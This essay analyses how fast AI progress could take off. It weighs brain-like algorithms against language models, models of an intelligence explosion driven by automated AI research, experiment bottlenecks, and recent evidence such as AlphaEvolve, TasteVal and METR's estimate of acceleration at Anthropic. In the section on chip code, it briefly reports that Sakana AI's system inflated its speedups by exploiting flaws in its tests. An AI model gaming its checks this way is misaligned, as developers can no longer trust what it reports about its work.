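Byrnes doesn't consider such comparisons strong evidence either way. He thinks a brain-like method would differ from language models in two ways that favour a sharper takeoff. First, its abilities would not depend on training data, so developers could skip most of the slow work of collecting and improving data. Second, training would take so little computing power that researchers could test ideas much faster. For example, a developer with 10,000 chips could run 250 of the 40-chip training runs at once and have all the results in two weeks.

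The second point holds only if the early versions are cheap as well, and Greenblatt thinks they won't be.

### An expensive version first

Greenblatt expects a worse version of the new method to come before the complete one. He thinks somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that can do large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

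He says the bottleneck is probably the time it takes to get from a method a thousand times less efficient than the brain to one that is as efficient. At the start of that period, AI would need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would already outperform them at some tasks.

A commenter estimated the brain's lifetime total at roughly 3 × 10^23 calculations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. A method a thousand times less efficient would need 3 × 10^26 calculations and cost about $200 million. That is a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so the largest developers could afford it, but they couldn't quickly scale it up by another factor of a thousand. The time needed to close the gap with better methods is:

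*years = log(efficiency deficit) / log(efficiency gain per year)*

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to close a 1,000-fold deficit |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years |
| 20-fold | 2.3 years |
| 32-fold | 2 years |

Common estimates of efficiency gains in language models range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and MIRI's estimate of catch-up efficiency is 20-fold. Researchers would have to exceed all these rates to achieve a thousandfold improvement in Byrnes's two years. Byrnes would presumably reply that cheap experiments make this possible, but if each full-scale test costs $200 million, experiments are not cheap, at least early in the period.

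One difficulty with Greenblatt's scenario is that somebody has to pay for the expensive version. A company might spend $200 million on an unfamiliar method if small systems improved steadily as they grew, because it could extrapolate. It would be much less likely to do so if the small systems achieved nothing of interest. The researchers would then have to keep improving the method on cheap hardware, and by the time it worked they might have removed most of the inefficiency, as Byrnes expects. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the method will show any promise at small scale.

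The same question affects what we can infer from Greenblatt's figures for Go. He estimates that a program like AlphaGo Zero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to play far better than the best human as it needs to match a skilled player. If the first human-level system costs $27,000 to train, 300 times as much is about $8 million, which a large developer could easily afford. If it costs $200 million, 300 times as much is $60 billion, and much of the improvement would have to come from better methods.

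Greenblatt also doubts that a simple method must be quick to develop. He says one could explain the core of modern language models in a 30-page guide, but developing them took many years of research. He thinks the brain is considerably more complex than these models, even counting only the parts that learn.

### Mixing the new method with language models

Developers might get useful results earlier by combining an incomplete brain-like method with imitation. Greenblatt suggests that even a human brain would probably perform better if someone could modify its learning algorithm and train it by imitation on the best data, using 10^26 calculations. People would try something similar with the new method to get early returns, which would make its progress more gradual.

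Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a module in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He thinks this would hinder her understanding. Being able to predict what Bob would say would certainly help her, but she could do that without copying him. He therefore expects a system that relies partly on imitation to be no better than a language model.

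Greenblatt said this wasn't the kind of imitation he had in mind. A language model that trains on a lot of computer code gets better at many other things, and people probably learn from one another in a similar way, but with less data and much worse memories. His argument doesn't depend on whether one calls this imitation or prediction, as long as data from people helps the system through the human range.

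Greenblatt's argument seems stronger. Alice's module would be a crude addition to a brain that already works well, whereas developers could try many combinations and keep the ones that helped. Byrnes is right that perhaps none of these combinations would help much, but his scenario requires nearly all of them to fail.

Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that this suggests a different future from the one Byrnes predicts. Language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, then a new method would overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of computing power. That would still be a big jump, but a few people with a small computer could not make it.

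### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt gave these rough estimates in 2025.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with computing power below that of 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has powerful AI | 3% |
| A jump worth at least two years of progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
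| A jump of that size at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence | 20% |
| Language models turn out to be the main route to human-level AI, if it arrives before 2035 | 65% |
| Developers reach superintelligence mainly by scaling up language models | about 30% |

Greenblatt gave the 3% assuming that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. He said he would give a slightly higher number in a formal forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely. He called the 65% poorly thought out, and could imagine revising it to anything between 30% and 90%.

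The 3% figure is for a much narrower event than the one Byrnes predicts, since Byrnes allows up to two years and doesn't limit the team to 32 chips. The 10% and 20% figures are more relevant to the argument for a sharp takeoff, because they are for a break in the trend, whoever causes it. Greenblatt put two years of progress at perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute.

Greenblatt's and Byrnes's forecasts for the length of takeoff also overlap. Greenblatt expects it to take roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. They disagree more about the world before takeoff. Greenblatt expects powerful and expensive AI to exist by then, while Byrnes thinks superintelligence will probably appear before the new method is in wide use, in a world not wildly different from today's.

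### Evolution's step-by-step search

Another participant in the discussion argued that the human brain is evidence against an all-or-nothing method. Evolution makes small changes and keeps those that help. It could hardly have assembled twenty components that do nothing until all of them are present, so each of the brain's innovations was probably useful when it appeared. AI researchers who rediscover them one by one should therefore get a series of gradually better systems. The participant conceded that one innovation could still be far more valuable than all the others.

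One objection was that researchers may not find the components in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that worked. But if someone takes a modern steam engine apart and copies it piece by piece, the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

The same commenter suggested that rat brains might already use all the fundamental ideas behind human intelligence. To get from rats to humans, evolution had to grow extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer, among other things, whereas an AI researcher might only have to change one number and buy more chips.

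Byrnes didn't dispute that a brain-like system would work badly before it worked well, but his claim is about what happens after it first does something impressive that language models can't. He thinks a system without some of the essential components wouldn't get that far, so it would work badly during the stage when nobody is paying attention. He also doubted that developers could improve language models by adding parts of the brain's design. They already know about most of the useful parts, such as feedback loops and learning from rewards, and he thinks the cortex is the part that matters.

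The other participant replied that this explains why the first impressive system might take a lot of work, but not why so little work would remain afterwards. If there are twenty innovations to find, the first few might give researchers AI that is very expensive to run, or only about as capable as an unskilled worker, and each of the rest could still be hard to discover. If five are enough to impress people, Byrnes's upper limit of 30 person-years leaves two person-years for each of the other fifteen.

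That objection seems right, and it also applies to the cortex, since a design with six layers and several types of neuron could easily contain half a dozen separate ideas. Evolution's method of search makes a completely useless predecessor unlikely. But the predecessors might still not be useful enough for people to notice, especially when language models already do most of the things a half-finished brain might do.

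### The Riemann hypothesis

A common objection to Byrnes is that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would already have found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly many years after people could have invented them, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions.

In 2025 he also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that this didn't show the proof had to be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took much work to discover.

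On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that several independent checks confirmed it.

The proof doesn't undermine Byrnes's use of the example. The problem resisted mathematicians for 167 years, and its solution surprised nearly everyone. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, of which this is one, by the end of the year.

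But AI had been solving steadily harder problems in the preceding months. OpenAI's models resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in September. The single result was a shock even though the ability behind it had been visibly improving for half a year. Such a shock is compatible with both Greenblatt's view and Byrnes's.

There is less support so far for the idea that the hidden answer is simple. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. However, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said he expected most of the proof's length to be unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, a group including Anthropic staff posted a version more than 200 times shorter.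 At about 76,000 lines, it is still very long, though somebody may yet find a simpler proof.

The rapid shortening is a small example of the large efficiency gains that come after a first success. The group had a fixed target because the theorems had to stay exactly the same, and a computer could check every change. But a shorter proof doesn't prove anything more, so shortening it is more like reducing the compute an existing AI needs than making the AI smarter.

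The proof is more of a problem for Byrnes's low opinion of language models. In the early 2026 interview, he said they struggle more the further they get from anything in their training data, and that they can't keep building new concepts on top of one another as human mathematicians have done. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, and a language model helped to find one within the year.

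It did have a lot of help. Torres describes months of repeated work under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) says Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore doesn't show that language models could develop a whole field by themselves. Williams also raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

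Two weeks after the announcement, Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, repeated his view that human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models.

If he is right about the algorithm, language models might find it. He expects them to be no more than useful research tools, like search engines. But he also estimates that the algorithm would train on a few dozen chips, which would make it easier for language models to do more than that. AI systems could automatically test such a method thousands of times, and they do best where they can check their answers.

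## Fast takeoff through automated AI research

Takeoff could be fast even if the systems just before human-level AI are nearly as good and developers have optimised them thoroughly. Once AI can do AI research, each improvement gives developers better AI researchers, or more of them, which may find the next improvement sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Because new chips take years to develop, researchers have recently focused mostly on whether better software could keep the process going on existing chips.

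### When progress speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, explains the idea with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, so progress slows down.

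The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. (Efficiency here includes ability: an improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.) One doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of total research, so the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is also twice as efficient as it was during the previous doubling, so the same chips do research twice as fast. That gives:

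*length of a doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows ten doublings, assuming the first takes three months. Together, they make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 14 months | 74 months |
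| 1 | the same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 4 days | 10 months |

At Greenblatt's rate of fifteenfold a year, more chips and better software together already double effective compute about every three months. When r is 1, AI researchers would therefore keep up roughly that pace without any new chips. When r is 2, they would complete the ten doublings about three times as fast, and the next ten would take nine days if nothing else slowed them.

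Takeoff can be fast even if r is below 1. If r is 0.7 but software efficiency first doubles in only a month, it still grows about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to AI's recent yearly growth from all sources, but it would start from AI that can already do all of AI research.

This route to a fast takeoff can also produce weak predecessors. When r is 2, about four of the ten doublings happen in the last month. The final system is about 16 times as efficient as the best one a month earlier, even though every step was the same size. Here the fast takeoff causes the large gap between the final system and its predecessors, whereas the original argument treats that gap as the cause of the takeoff.

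### How many doublings are left

There is a limit to how efficient software can become on the same chips. Near that limit, r has to fall towards zero, and any gains that developers make before AI takes over the research leave less for AI to improve.

A developer whose chips run at 2% of their maximum speed can double utilisation 5.6 times before reaching 100%, while one at 40% can double it only 1.3 times. Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research takes three months. If ten doublings remain, the process takes ten months and yields a 1,024-fold gain. If developers have already made half of those doublings, it takes a little over eight months and yields only a 32-fold gain. Earlier optimisation therefore reduces the total gain much more than it shortens the process.

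Nobody knows how many more doublings in training efficiency are possible from better methods and data. Eth and Davidson compare AI with the human brain, which by their rough estimate performs about 10^24 calculations between birth and productive adulthood. Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 is about 500 times that, so training efficiency could double about nine times before it matched the brain's. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible.

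### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson built a much larger model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute.

In a simple version of the model without any help from AI, crossing that gap took eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully, with extra bottlenecks, lengthened this to twelve. Including AI's contribution to research and the economy cut it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs and got a median of about three years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

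Astral Codex Ten reproduces a calculation that explains why the last step is short. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work per doubling. The easy ideas will be gone by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, so it assumes that a doubling will then take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. If the first such AI takes 10^32 calculations to train over four months, a tenth of the training chips can run about 100 million copies. They would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson estimates roughly a month.

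The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can usefully work at once. Davidson's full model includes a penalty for working in parallel and another for bottlenecks. Scott Alexander found that the explosion disappeared when he set either penalty to an extreme value, but he thought such values didn't fit what economists observe elsewhere.

Some of the model's inputs are now badly out of date. It had full automation arriving in about 2043 and investors recognising AI's importance only in the 2030s.

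### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past gains in software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. If a field's software efficiency doubled three times while its total research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5. Eth and Davidson collect such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
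| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation problem | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4, very roughly |

They give image recognition the most weight, and mention an unpublished analysis by Epoch AI suggesting that r is at least as high for language models. They then raise the estimate to about 1 to 4 to account for gains it leaves out, such as new abilities and better software around the model. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power, which these AI researchers would lack.

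The estimate of r depends more on the adjustments than on the measurements. Each upward adjustment could double r, and the final one halves it, so reasonable people could accept the same data and still disagree about whether r is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson put the chance that progress accelerates on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, if people don't deliberately slow it down.

### Whether experiments would hold it back

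The most serious objection to this kind of takeoff is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as ideas. Adding a million researchers to a laboratory with the same number of chips might produce mostly queues. Economists often describe such cases with a formula like this, where labour and computing power are both measured relative to their present level:

*research speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

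The equal weights are only for illustration. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, research speed becomes the square root of labour times computing power. At −0.5, the value Davidson chose for bottlenecks in 2023, a shortage of either input is a much greater problem. With computing power fixed, the two versions give:

| Research labour | Research speed, ρ = 0 | Research speed, ρ = −0.5 |
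|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 3.9 times |

In the right-hand column, no amount of labour can make research more than four times as fast.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments remain informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much compute. But if each new generation of AI needs proportionally larger experiments, much of the saving disappears. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving the software around existing models.

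The history of language models gives some reason to think that fixed hardware would slow research. Some methods improve efficiency more at larger scale, so part of the past gain came from bigger computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the work of Gundlach and colleagues to estimate this effect. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but it would have risen only about 155-fold if they had stayed at 10^18 calculations. That is about seven doublings instead of fourteen. The same correction would reduce an r of 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

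The note also gives an argument for faster progress. If larger computers make new kinds of improvement possible, AI that takes over research at a much larger scale than today's might find many that nobody has looked for. This could be true, but it depends on methods nobody has found, while the evidence for slower progress comes from methods researchers have measured.

Training time is another obstacle. If each new generation of AI takes two months to train, better ideas alone can't make generations arrive every week. But developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If each run takes 90% as long as the one before, even an endless series takes only 20 months in total, and at 75% it takes eight months. Gains used this way can't also make the AI more capable, which slows the process down. Davidson estimated that the need to retrain would make the period from full automation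 to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

### AI that already writes chip code

AI can help with hardware optimisation before it reaches human level in all of AI research. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the models build on the best ones. It sped up one of the basic calculations in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. That calculation was a small part of the work, so the whole training run became about 1% shorter. AlphaEvolve also made a version of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster, and found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing power.

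These savings are useful to a company with Google's costs, and they form a small feedback loop, since Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training. But doubling efficiency would take about 70 gains of 1%.

Chip code suits this method because a computer can check whether a new program is faster and gives the same answer, but the check has to be sound. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made some chip programs 10 to 100 times as fast, then acknowledged that the system had exploited flaws in the tests.

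More recent agents have improved code that experts had already optimised. In the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, agents tried to beat a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on chips and AI use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models found nothing that held up in repeated testing. People achieve a 1% gain with very roughly $2,500 worth of their time, so the agents were still expensive by comparison. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the agents' gains, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target. Both companies have since released stronger models.

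This weakens the argument from neglected hardware optimisation. Developers are using AI to make these gains as soon as it can find them, so human-level AI will start with code that earlier AI has already improved.

### Choosing experiments

Writing fast code is only part of research. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI's ability to choose good ones matters more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this ability on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The models and human experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. A total of 24 experts took part, and *TasteVal* compares the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

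Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this expert standard (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to reaching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025 and every 14 months before that.

This bears directly on the compute objection, because choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as running them on a chip that is twice as fast. But the models' final scores rose less dramatically, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores tend to rise more slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

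Progress on these problems was also easier to measure than in most frontier research, because every attempt had a quick, reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the human ones, which suggests that the problems mostly rewarded combining known methods well. *TasteVal* therefore gives good evidence that AI can save experimental compute on well-defined problems, but it doesn't test whether AI can pick the problems or invent something like the Transformer.

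### Acceleration at Anthropic

A more direct way to look for the feedback loop is to see whether a company that uses a lot of AI in its research is progressing faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen people. METR found that progress on Anthropic's index of ability since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

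Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributes so much of the acceleration to AI. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

A twofold acceleration would mean that AI has sped up researchers' work by much more than twofold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress comes from both better software and more computing power, so software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better software depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally, as in the ρ = 0 version of the formula, tripling research speed takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder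 to find, Cotra estimates that about ten times as much is needed. Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold increase.

Even if the staff are right, this doesn't show how severe the experimental bottleneck will be. A twelvefold increase in labour gives a research speed of 3.5 in one version of the formula and 2.4 in the other, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to show which version is right. The versions differ much more at a hundredfold increase, but nobody has yet reported an increase that large.

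### Forecasts for the next few years

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved their dates only slightly earlier. They had begun to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because people disagreed so much about how to extend METR's time horizons.

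In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They started from the premise that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which roughly follows from METR's figures, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. Under even their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%.

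They used several methods to estimate when AI could replace the researchers. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research judgement linearly gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, gives an earlier median, February 2027, because it includes further acceleration as AI takes over more research. These dates are close together partly because the methods rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic. If the true acceleration is nearer the 1.4-fold that METR found across all developers, several of the dates would be later.

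Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model. The chance that better research judgement alone would sustain accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgement improves as quickly in frontier research as on problems that need a single chip.

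Ege Erdil, whose earlier work at Epoch AI produced several of the estimates of r, expects slower progress. In April 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that full automation was probably decades away. Erdil has long argued that computing power and the number of researchers grew together, so we can't tell from the historical record how much researchers could have achieved without the extra computing power.

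The two sides could learn a good deal in the next year or two about how much experiments limit software progress. If AI increases research labour a hundredfold while a company's computing power stays about the same, software progress should become roughly ten times as fast if experiments are a mild bottleneck, but only about three times as fast if they are a severe one. Companies keep buying chips, so anyone making this comparison will have to subtract the effect of the new chips, and will also need the kind of data that Anthropic redacted.
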